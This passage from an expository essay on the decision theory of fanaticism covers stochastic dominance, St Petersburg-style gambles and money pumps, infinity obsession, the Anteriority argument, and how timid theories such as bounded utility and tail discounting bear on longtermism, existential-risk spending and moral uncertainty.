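Wilkinson relies on an earlier theorem of Tarsney's about stochastic dominance. One prospect stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level. For any target for the total value of the world, a small sure gain makes the difference only if the background value, which our choice doesn't affect, falls just short of the target. An enormous gain with a small probability makes the difference if the gain occurs and the background falls short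 by any amount up to the size of the gain. If our uncertainty about the background is wide enough, and the probabilities of very good and very bad backgrounds fall slowly enough, the long shot is more likely to reach the target, whatever the target is. It then stochastically dominates the safe option, and almost every decision theory ranks it higher.

Next, suppose you study the Indus Valley until you know exactly how much value there was. Under the principle Russell calls Background Independence, a known and fixed amount of distant value doesn't affect which option is better. You would therefore conclude that the long shot is no better than the safe option, and you can predict this before you start. Wilkinson finds it absurd to rank the long shot higher now, when you know that any discovery would make you withdraw that judgment.

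Someone who puts a single ceiling on the value of the whole world can reject Background Independence. For her, archaeological findings could change which option is better, because they show how close the world already is to the ceiling. She never has to make a judgment that she knows any further evidence would overturn, but her decisions about charity today may depend on what archaeologists discover about the past.

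### A gamble better than each of its outcomes

Barrett argues that fanatics face nearly the same problems that arise for every moderate theory, meaning every theory that rejects fanaticism. Fanatics also have problems of their own, and the best known comes from the St Petersburg gamble. In its modern form, the gamble has a 1/2 chance of yielding 2 units of utility, a 1/4 chance of yielding 4, a 1/8 chance of yielding 8, and so on without end. Each possibility adds one unit to the expected utility, which is therefore infinite, although every possible prize is finite.

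Beckstead and Thomas show that one can build a similar gamble from recklessness alone, without assuming expected utility theory.

1. Start with any payoff *x*₀. By recklessness, there is a payoff *x*₁ such that a 1/2 chance of *x*₁ is better than *x*₀ for sure.
2. In the same way, there is an *x*₂ such that a 1/4 chance of it is better than *x*₁ for sure, an *x*₃ such that a 1/8 chance of it is better than *x*₂ for sure, and so on.
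3. Let G be the gamble that pays *x*₁ with probability 1/2, *x*₂ with probability 1/4, *x*₃ with probability 1/8, and so on.
4. G is at least as good as a 1/4 chance of *x*₂ and nothing otherwise, because G pays at least as much whatever happens. That chance is better than *x*₁ for sure, so G is better than *x*₁. The same reasoning shows that G is better than *x*₂, *x*₃ and every other payoff.

If someone ranks simple prospects by the expected number of lives saved, the prizes in G, starting from one life, could be 3, 13, 105, 1,681, 53,793 and so on. She would prefer G to any of its possible prizes.

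This conflicts with what Beckstead and Thomas call prospect-outcome dominance, the principle that one prospect is better than another if it is better than every possible outcome of the other. Since G is better than each of its own outcomes, the principle implies that G is better than itself. A reckless person can avoid the contradiction only by giving up this principle or the even more compelling one used in step 4, that one prospect is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens.

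The main timid theories avoid the problem. With a bounded utility function, the expected utility of a gamble is an average of the utilities of its outcomes, so it can't exceed all of them. A tail discounter with a threshold of 0.00001 ignores every prize from the eighteenth onwards, so G is worth no more than the seventeenth prize.

Tarsney uses gambles like G to build a money pump. The prize in each gamble depends on how many flips a fair coin takes to land tails. Two of the gambles below use a blue coin and the third uses a green one.

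| Gamble | Lives saved if tails comes on flip 1 | Flip 2 | Flip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better Blue | 105 | 1,681 | 53,793 |
| Blue | 13 | 105 | 1,681 |
| Green | 3 | 13 | 105 |

A fanatic must choose between Blue and Better Blue. If she chooses Better Blue, she will see the result of the blue flips and can then swap her prize for the Green gamble, with the green coin still unflipped. She knows that she would swap whatever she won, whether 105 lives or 53,793, because Green is better than any single payoff in the sequence. Choosing Better Blue therefore amounts to choosing Green. Blue is better than Green, so she chooses Blue and is certain to save fewer lives than if she had taken Better Blue and kept the prize.

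As with Kosonen's pump, she could avoid the loss by sticking to a plan made in advance, but Tarsney doubts that such a plan should override her later preferences. He thinks the fanatic's best reply is to accept the loss. When a choice involves infinitely many possibilities, a rational person may be unable to coordinate with her later self, which is bad luck and does not make her irrational.

Kosonen's money pump against tail discounting needs only a lottery with a few outcomes, so the discounter can less easily attribute the problem to infinity. A ceiling on utility avoids Tarsney's pump as well.

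### Infinite payoffs

Recklessness is a claim about finite payoffs, but it also has consequences for infinite ones. Suppose one action gives you a one-in-a-trillion chance of an infinitely long happy life, and the alternative is a million happy years for sure. By recklessness, there is some finite number of happy years such that a one-in-a-trillion chance of that many is better than the million. Living happily forever is better than living happily for any finite time, so the same chance of living forever is at least as good as the chance of that finite number of years. By transitivity, it is better than the million years. The general result, which Beckstead and Thomas call infinity obsession, is that any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, is better than any finite payoff for sure.

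Infinity obsession and one further principle together imply that a higher chance of an infinite payoff is always better, whatever finite goods one gives up to get it. The principle is that A is better than B if A is at least as good supposing some event happens, and better supposing it doesn't. Let A give a slightly higher chance of the infinite payoff and nothing otherwise, while B gives a slightly lower chance and a finite consolation prize otherwise. Suppose that A yields the infinite payoff whenever B does, so that the two are equally good in those cases. In all other cases, B yields the finite prize and A still has some chance of the infinite payoff, which is better by infinity obsession. The principle then implies that A is better overall.

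If current cosmology does not rule out infinite value, almost everything we do will change its probability at least slightly. A reckless person may then have to devote everything to raising that probability, or may have no idea what to do because she cannot tell which actions raise it. Barrett thinks it would be suspiciously convenient if the effects always cancelled out.

Beckstead and Thomas suggest one way to soften this. A flourishing civilisation is probably in the best position to find infinite value, if there is any, so pursuing infinite value may still involve protecting the future, as we usually have reason to do. But the reasons would be strange, since the main point of avoiding lung cancer would be to live long enough for someone to discover a way of giving you infinite value.

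They also describe a case, "Infinite research vs. utopia", in which the two aims conflict. Our descendants have reached the limits of technology and are correctly confident, but not certain, that infinite value is impossible. They can spend their vast resources building an extremely good finite utopia or searching for a way to achieve infinite value. If they are obsessed with infinity, they will probably spend nearly everything on the search. As it keeps failing, they will grow more confident that it is hopeless, but they will continue as long as any doubt remains.

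A bounded utility function prevents this if it also assigns bounded utility to infinite payoffs. Tail discounting offers weaker protection. If our descendants put the chance of infinite value at one in 1,000, and the discounting threshold is one in 100,000, a tail discounter who assigns infinite value to success will also keep searching.

### Principles that fail in infinite cases

The galaxy argument and Wilkinson's argument both depend on general principles that seem hard to deny. Russell shows that, in cases with infinitely many possible outcomes, these principles either contradict others that are just as plausible or count against fanaticism.

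His argument against Separability adapts a proof by Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane, which Zachary Goodsell applied to population ethics. Suppose that only the number of happy lives matters. Let W be a lottery that creates *w* lives, where *w* is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. The lotteries X and Y also depend on an extra coin flip.

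| Lottery | Lives if the extra coin lands heads | Lives if it lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 2*w* − 1 |
| Y | 2*w* − 1 | 1 |
| X and Y together | 2*w* | 2*w* |
| Two copies of W | 2*w* | 2*w* |

X creates 1 life with probability 1/2, 3 with probability 1/4, 7 with probability 1/8, and so on, and Y has the same chances. W creates one more life at each of these probabilities, so it is better than both X and Y. By Separability, W here and another copy of W in a distant galaxy must be better than X here and Y there. But the two combinations always create the same number of lives.

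One could restrict Separability to prospects with finitely many outcomes. The restricted principle is consistent and is strong enough for the galaxy argument. But Russell questions what would justify the restriction. If distant lives are irrelevant because we cannot affect them, they are equally irrelevant when there are infinitely many possible outcomes.

Wilkinson's argument is weaker because it needs a background with infinitely many possible outcomes. It assumes that if X would be no better than Y whatever you learned, then X is no better than Y now. Fanatics violate this principle themselves. If two independent gambles are like G but one has slightly better prizes, that one is better. Yet once you learn its outcome, whatever it is, you would rather have the other gamble. So fanatics also make judgments they know they would reject if they learned more, which is the fault Wilkinson finds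 in their opponents.

Tarsney finds the same kind of conflict in what he considers the strongest argument for fanaticism, the Argument from Anteriority. Anteriority is the principle that two prospects are equally good if they give every possible person the same chances of existing and of having each level of welfare. The argument starts from the assumption that creating 2,000 happy people would be better than some good outcome we could have for sure.

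1. Imagine a lottery with a million equally likely results, each of which creates a different group of 2,000 happy people. Every result is better than the sure outcome, so the lottery is better too.
2. Rearrange the lottery so that one result creates all million groups and the others create nobody. Each possible person still has a one-in-a-million chance of a happy life, so by Anteriority the new lottery is exactly as good as the old one.
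3. By transitivity, a one-in-a-million chance of creating two billion happy people is better than the sure outcome.

Using larger groups, and more of them, can make the sure outcome as good and the probability as small as we like. The argument assumes only that adding enough happy people can make any outcome better than any other, and that one prospect is better than another if every outcome of the first is better than every outcome of the second.

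With infinitely many possible results, these assumptions conflict once we add that enough unhappy people can make any outcome worse than any other. Suppose two prospects each have results with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and each result adds a new group of people who also exist in every later result. In the first prospect, each group is happy in the result where it first appears and unhappy in all the later ones. The second prospect reverses this. Each result is as probable as all the later ones combined, so each person has the same chances in both prospects, and by Anteriority the two are equally good. But we can make each new group large enough to outweigh all the earlier groups. Every result of the first prospect is then better than adding no one, and every result of the second is worse.

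The contradiction does not refute the argument about the million groups, because that argument is entirely finite. A fanatic can restrict Anteriority to finite cases, as Tarsney acknowledges, and many sound principles fail in infinite ones. Tarsney instead thinks the conflict suggests that Anteriority was mistaken from the start. He doubts that there is any deep fact about which person in one possible world is the same as a person in another, though he does not expect this to convince everyone.

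The Great Escape is a more direct objection to Anteriority because it involves no infinities. A defender of timidity needs such an objection, since if she accepts the other assumptions, she has to reject Anteriority in the finite case too. She can say that the original lottery is better because it guarantees 2,000 happy lives, while the rearranged one will almost certainly create none, even though each possible person has the same chance of a happy life in both.

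## What timidity means for longtermism and existential risk

The best-known argument for longtermism multiplies a very small probability by a very large number of lives. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Nick Bostrom conservatively estimated that early extinction would prevent 10^16 future lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10^-8, would then save 100 million lives in expectation.

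Bostrom also estimated that a civilisation spread across space could support at least 10^52 digital lives. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, quotes his claim that, even if this estimate has just a one percent chance of being correct, lowering existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth 10^20 lives (a hundred billion times a billion). Multiplying the figures actually gives 10^30, so Bostrom understated his result by a factor of ten billion.

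Strong longtermists hold that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) use expected value to argue for this view, and they admit that one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail is if the right decision theory is non-fanatical. They think nobody can yet settle the question confidently, but they tentatively conclude that the argument survives, partly because Beckstead and Thomas showed that a transitive theory can avoid fanaticism only by being timid.

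### How small the probabilities are

Greaves and MacAskill also doubt that the probabilities are small enough to raise concerns about fanaticism, at least for a society. Cycling 35 miles or driving 500 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and we don't usually consider it fanatical to wear a helmet or a seat belt. They suggest that $1 billion of well-targeted spending has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe caused by AI, which is at least ten times as high.

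For an individual, the probabilities are much smaller. Suppose that $10 billion would lower extinction risk by one in 100,000, and that a donor gives $10,000 with a proportional effect. Her gift would lower the risk by a millionth of that, or one in 100 billion, though Greaves and MacAskill give the figure as one in ten billion. They concede that few ordinary precautions depend on such a small probability. Wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive lowers the risk of death by about one in a billion, and people may have other reasons for doing it. Greaves and MacAskill are inclined to trust our intuitions about society's choice and distrust those about very small probabilities.

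A theory that ignores the donor's chance but not society's can also make what each person should do conflict with what the group should do. If a million donors each ignore one chance in 100 billion, together they forgo a one-in-100,000 reduction in risk that they may all agree is worth buying. Kosonen discusses this kind of conflict as an "each-we dilemma".

Estimates of how much each dollar can reduce extinction risk vary widely. Benjamin Todd suggested in 2017 that $100 billion could lower the risk by one percentage point, or 10^-13 per dollar. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated in the same year that $250 billion spent on biosecurity could lower the extinction risk from biotechnology by at least one percent of its current level. If that risk is one in 1,000, the minimum reduction is 4 × 10^-17 per dollar, which is 1/2,500 of Todd's estimate.

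The value of survival is just as uncertain. David Thorstad argues that surviving this century is worth much less if the risk stays high afterwards. If humanity has a 20 percent chance of dying out in every century and survives this one, it can expect to last about four more full centuries. At ten billion lives per century, that is 40 billion lives instead of 10^16.

Longtermists often reply that we live in a "time of perils", after which existential risk will fall sharply. Tarsney thinks it would be overconfident to give this hypothesis a probability below 0.1 percent. A 0.1 percent chance of 10^16 lives is worth ten trillion lives in expectation, so the reply restores much of the longtermist argument. A longtermist can also multiply a credence of one in 10^18 by Bostrom's 10^52 lives to get 10^34. Tarsney acknowledges that this kind of reply relies on the fanaticism of expected value. Someone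 with a ceiling on utility can't use the second calculation, because for her a future of 10^52 lives is hardly better than one of 10^16.

### Small probabilities and small differences

Greaves and MacAskill describe longtermist projects as offering tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. Tarsney argues that this describes the difference a donor makes, while the outcomes themselves are not improbable. Humanity isn't certain to die out unless she gives. It may have an 80 percent chance of surviving, and her donation raises that chance very slightly. Voting is similar, since a candidate usually has a reasonable chance of winning whether or not you turn up. Tarsney compares two kinds of choice, which one can illustrate as follows:

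- You can gain one unit of value for sure, or take a two-in-a-million chance of a million units.
- You already have a 49.9999 percent chance of gaining a million units. You can add one unit whatever happens, or raise the chance to 50.0001 percent.

In both cases, the long shot adds two units of expected value and the safe option adds one. Tarsney expects anyone who finds the long shot fanatical in the first case to find it so in the second, where no outcome is improbable. But a theory can reject the long shot in the first case and still recommend it in the second.

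Tail discounting ignores only the extreme outcomes of a prospect. If extinction has a 20 percent chance, a tail discounter with a small threshold values a tiny reduction in that chance almost exactly as an expected value maximiser does. She can't ignore even an unlikely cause of extinction, such as an asteroid with a one-in-a-million chance of striking this century, because she applies her threshold to the total probability of an outcome as bad as extinction, whatever causes it.

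Barrett's difference-making discounting ignores the individual donor's contribution, because it applies the threshold to the difference she makes. Tarsney objects that we should ultimately care about how well things turn out, not how much difference we made.

Bounded utility gives more varied results. Suppose the utility of a world with *x* lives is *x*/(*x* + 10^10), and there will be 10^10 lives if humanity dies out soon and 10^16 if it doesn't. The table shows how large a reduction in extinction risk must be to match saving 1,000 lives for sure.

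| Risk of extinction | Lives elsewhere | Reduction needed with bounded utility | Reduction needed on expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | none | 10^-8 | 10^-13 |
| 1 percent | none | 5 × 10^-10 | 10^-13 |
| 1 in a million | none | 5 × 10^-14 | 10^-13 |
| 20 percent | 10^20 | 10^-13 | 10^-13 |

In the first row, extinction has a utility of 0.5 and survival a utility of almost 1, so lowering the risk by some amount adds half that amount to expected utility. Saving 1,000 lives adds 2.5 × 10^-8 if humanity dies out and almost nothing if it survives. With a 20 percent risk of extinction, the expected gain is 5 × 10^-9, the same as from lowering the risk by 10^-8.

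This agent therefore demands a reduction 100,000 times as large as an expected value maximiser does, but it may still cost less than saving 1,000 lives. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimated in January 2025 that its most cost-effective programme saves a life for about $3,500, so saving 1,000 lives costs about $3.5 million. A reduction of 10^-8 costs $100,000 at Todd's rate but $250 million on the more cautious biosecurity estimate, so whether she sides with the longtermist depends on which estimate is right.

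The required reduction shrinks as extinction becomes less likely. The 1,000 lives matter to her almost entirely if humanity dies out, so they count for less when extinction is unlikely, while a given reduction in risk is still worth as much. If the risk is one in a million, she values reducing it twice as highly as an expected value maximiser does. The last row adds 10^20 lives in places we can't affect, and the required reduction returns to the expected value figure because her utility function is almost straight over the range our choice affects. So her priorities depend on distant lives, as they do in the galaxy case.

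Timidity can also make her more protective of humanity's survival. In the first row, she would refuse to raise extinction risk by two in a million, however many more people would live if humanity survived. A future with 10^16 lives already has a utility within a millionth of the ceiling, so adding more lives can't make up for the extra risk. An expected value maximiser would accept the same extra risk for a future with 0.0003% more lives.

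### Always preferring the sure improvement

A critic of longtermism might want a stricter rule, under which a large enough sure improvement to the world always beats a small enough shift in probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Tarsney uses the name General Anti-Fanaticism for the claim that rationality requires following this rule. The rule applies whatever the initial probabilities are, so it covers small reductions in a 20 percent risk of extinction as well as in a remote one.

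He thinks the most natural way to satisfy it is quantile discounting. To compare two prospects, you line up the outcomes of each from worst to best and compare them percentile by percentile. If one prospect is better at almost every percentile, you prefer it, however much worse it is at the rest. Suppose one option saves 1,000 lives and another lowers extinction risk from 20 percent to 19.99 percent. Saving the lives gives a better result at every percentile except those between 19.99 and 20, so someone who ignores differences across less than 0.2 percent of the range will save the lives.

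Tarsney proves that any such rule leads to cycles. In one example, a draw has 1,000 equally likely numbers, and a rescue programme saves 1,001 lives whichever number comes up. Each revision adds one life to the total for every number, then subtracts 1,001 lives from one total that has not yet been cut.

| Revisions | Lives saved on the numbers with a cut | Lives saved on the other numbers |
|---|---|---|
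| 0 | no such numbers | 1,001 |
| 1 | 1 | 1,002 |
| 2 | 2 | 1,003 |
| 999 | 999 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | no such numbers |

Each revision improves the outcome at 99.9 percent of the quantiles, so the quantile discounter prefers it to the previous version. But the original programme saved 1,001 lives and the final one saves 1,000 for certain, so she must also prefer the original to the final one. Her preferences therefore form a cycle.

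The general proof needs only three further assumptions: every outcome could be better, getting a better outcome for certain is preferable to getting a worse one for certain, and rational preferences do not form cycles. The ban on cycles is weaker than transitivity. Tarsney considers it the easiest of the three to reject, but still thinks rejecting it is a very serious drawback.

He notes that this drawback is less serious for someone who ignores only differences below 10^-15. She need not have any cycle shorter than 10^15 steps, so she would be hard to exploit. But small risks can accumulate without anyone trying to exploit her. A civilisation that accepted a one-in-10,000 risk of extinction every year for some modest benefit would have only about a 37 percent chance of lasting 10,000 years.

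One can also avoid the cycle by letting utility reach a maximum, for instance by assigning the highest possible utility to every world at least as good as a trillion long, happy lives. Once the world is that good, saving another life carries no weight in one's decisions, which Tarsney finds implausible. A timid theory that has neither cycles nor a maximum utility therefore can't always favour a large sure improvement over a tiny shift in probability, so it gives no general reason to reject Bostrom's argument. If the theory is also transitive and ranks every pair of options, it must sometimes favour the tiny shift.

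### Permissivism and background uncertainty

In 2023, Tarsney concluded that people who dislike fanaticism should allow incomplete preferences, under which neither the safe option nor the long shot is preferable, but the two aren't equally good either. Someone with such preferences could accept many of the revisions to the rescue programme, as long as she lets her past choices constrain her later ones. After 999 revisions, she is committed to ranking the current version at least as high as the original. Since the original is better than the final version, she must refuse the last revision.

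By 2026, he had developed this into a view he calls Constrained Permissivism. It permits a person to maximise expected utility with a ceiling on utility, or to have incomplete preferences that are neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical. It forbids full fanaticism because of money pumps built on gambles like the St Petersburg gamble, and it forbids General Anti-Fanaticism because of the cycles. A person can still come very close to fanaticism, for example by valuing lives linearly up to some incomprehensibly large number. In Beckstead and Thomas's terms, the transitive preferences this view allows, including the incomplete ones, are timid because they avoid recklessness.

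Tarsney acknowledges the worry that his view permits too much, since two donors could agree on every fact and still rationally disagree about whether to fund vaccines or extinction research. He replies that we have less freedom than this in real decisions, because we are very uncertain how much value exists in parts of the world we can't affect.

Tarsney's theorem, which Wilkinson used in the Indus Valley argument, shows that enough background uncertainty makes an option with higher expected value stochastically dominant. Tarsney also proved a limit on this result: however uncertain the background is, an option with higher expected value can fail to dominate if its advantage depends on small enough probabilities of extreme enough outcomes.

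The limit has a simple approximate form when the long shot has an enormous payoff and the background has suitably heavy tails. Let *s* be the number of lives the safe option saves, and let *R* be the interquartile range of the background value, measured in lives (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of what we think that value might be). The long shot dominates if its probability of success exceeds about *s*/*R*. Roughly, if the background value could lie anywhere in a range *R* lives wide, saving *s* lives has at most about an *s*/*R* chance of taking the total past any given target.

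Tarsney bases his estimate of *R* on past life on Earth. Nobody knows, even to within an order of magnitude, how many vertebrates have ever lived, or whether their lives were good on average. If the average vertebrate counts for at least a ten-thousandth of a human, he thinks 10^14 human lives is a conservative figure for *R*. A long shot then beats saving one life if its chance of success is above 10^-14.

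A donor with $3,500 could save about one life through GiveWell's top programme. If she spent it on reducing extinction risk instead, she would lower that risk by about 1.4 × 10^-13 on the cautious biosecurity estimate, and by 3.5 × 10^-10 on Todd's. Tarsney divides both figures by 100, because humanity might survive without achieving most of its potential. This gives 1.4 × 10^-15, which is below the threshold, and 3.5 × 10^-12, which is above it. He thinks a careful analysis would probably favour reducing extinction risk, since even one percent credence in Todd's estimate is enough to pass the threshold.

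If so, bounded utility and tail discounting both support the longtermist's donation, because both respect stochastic dominance. A lower ceiling would make no difference, since dominance depends only on the ranking of outcomes, not on how much better one is than another. The conclusion depends heavily on counting animals. If only human lives mattered, *R* might be a few billion lives, and the donor's chance would fall far short of the threshold. A difference-making discounter can also resist the argument, because she compares what her options would change, not the total value of the world.

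Even on Tarsney's figures, stochastic dominance does not always require maximizing expected value. There is always a minuscule chance that you carry a new pathogen that could wipe out humanity. With 10^52 lives at stake, maximizing expected value might require you to wear full protective equipment to work and never visit a restaurant. The chance that these precautions would prevent extinction is probably too small, relative to the burden they impose, for stochastic dominance to require them. A timid person can therefore refuse them while still supporting research into pandemics.

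### Uncertainty about which theory is right

Someone who accepts a timid theory may still have some doubt about it. Beckstead and Thomas argue that, on a popular approach to moral uncertainty, this doubt is enough to make her reckless. Their argument has three assumptions:

- Each moral theory in which she has some credence ranks prospects by expected utility, using its own utility function.
- Her own preferences also maximise expected utility.
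- If all these theories rank A at least as high as B, she does not prefer B. If at least one of them also ranks A higher, she prefers A.

John Harsanyi's theorem about combining different people's preferences applies equally to combining theories. Given these assumptions, it implies that her utility function must be a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions, with positive weights. If one of those functions has no upper bound, neither does the sum, so she is reckless.

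For example, suppose one theory values saving *x* lives at *x*/(*x* + 10^10), and another counts lives. If the second has a weight of 10^-30, her utility is *x*/(*x* + 10^10) + 10^-30 × *x*. Saving 10^16 lives for sure has a utility of about 1. A one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10^50 lives has an expected utility of about 100 million, so she chooses the gamble. The weights do not have to equal her credences, and if the second theory had a smaller positive weight, she would still choose the gamble for a large enough prize.

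Beckstead and Thomas note that the assumption about agreement between theories is most plausible if learning which theory is true would not change the probabilities of the outcomes. They also assume that, on every theory, larger payoffs are better. Otherwise, a theory on which additional lives are bad could cancel out one on which they are good. They find it hard to deny that one should have some credence in a reckless theory, given the problems with the alternatives.

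Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, reaches a similar conclusion about the rule of maximising expected choiceworthiness. Choiceworthiness is the strength of the moral reasons to choose an option, according to a given theory. Putting a ceiling on one theory's scale doesn't help if the agent also takes seriously a theory without one, such as a theory that adds up everyone's welfare. One could reply that moral theories must have a ceiling because rational utility functions must. Baker answers that a person who is really uncertain about morality can't rule out theories without one, and that it seems rational to value each extra happy day equally.

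Baker also rejects statistical normalisation, which rescales the theories so that none dominates merely because its numbers are larger. He thinks this avoids fanaticism only by making the rule insensitive to how much is at stake. He argues that the problem favours other approaches to moral uncertainty.

One such approach is My Favourite Theory, which Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended in 2014. On this approach, you follow the theory in which you have the most credence, so a person who is most confident in a timid theory can remain timid. But it gives no weight to the other theories you find plausible. If your favourite theory ranks an equal and an unequal distribution the same, you must be indifferent between them, even if you have almost as much credence in a theory that ranks the equal one higher.

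Externalists such as Brian Weatherson deny that there are interesting norms for responding to one's own moral uncertainty. On this view, if timidity is true, a person's mistaken credence in recklessness gives her no reason to be reckless. This avoids the argument, but it doesn't help someone decide how her doubts should affect a donation.

The conclusion of Harsanyi's theorem can also be avoided through its first assumption, that each theory ranks prospects by expected utility. Tail discounting and Buchak's theory do not, so the theorem does not directly apply to someone with some credence in either. That person would still need a rule for combining the theories. If the theories share a common scale, one option is to take the credence-weighted median of their scores for each prospect. Another is a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest five percent before averaging.

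She would then not have to take a long shot just because a reckless theory in which she has four percent credence gives it an enormous score. But both rules can ignore a theory that breaks a tie between the others, so they violate the assumption about agreement. The trimmed mean also has a threshold, like tail discounting. If her credence in the reckless theory rises from four to six percent, some of its score remains after trimming, and a large enough prize will again outweigh everything else.
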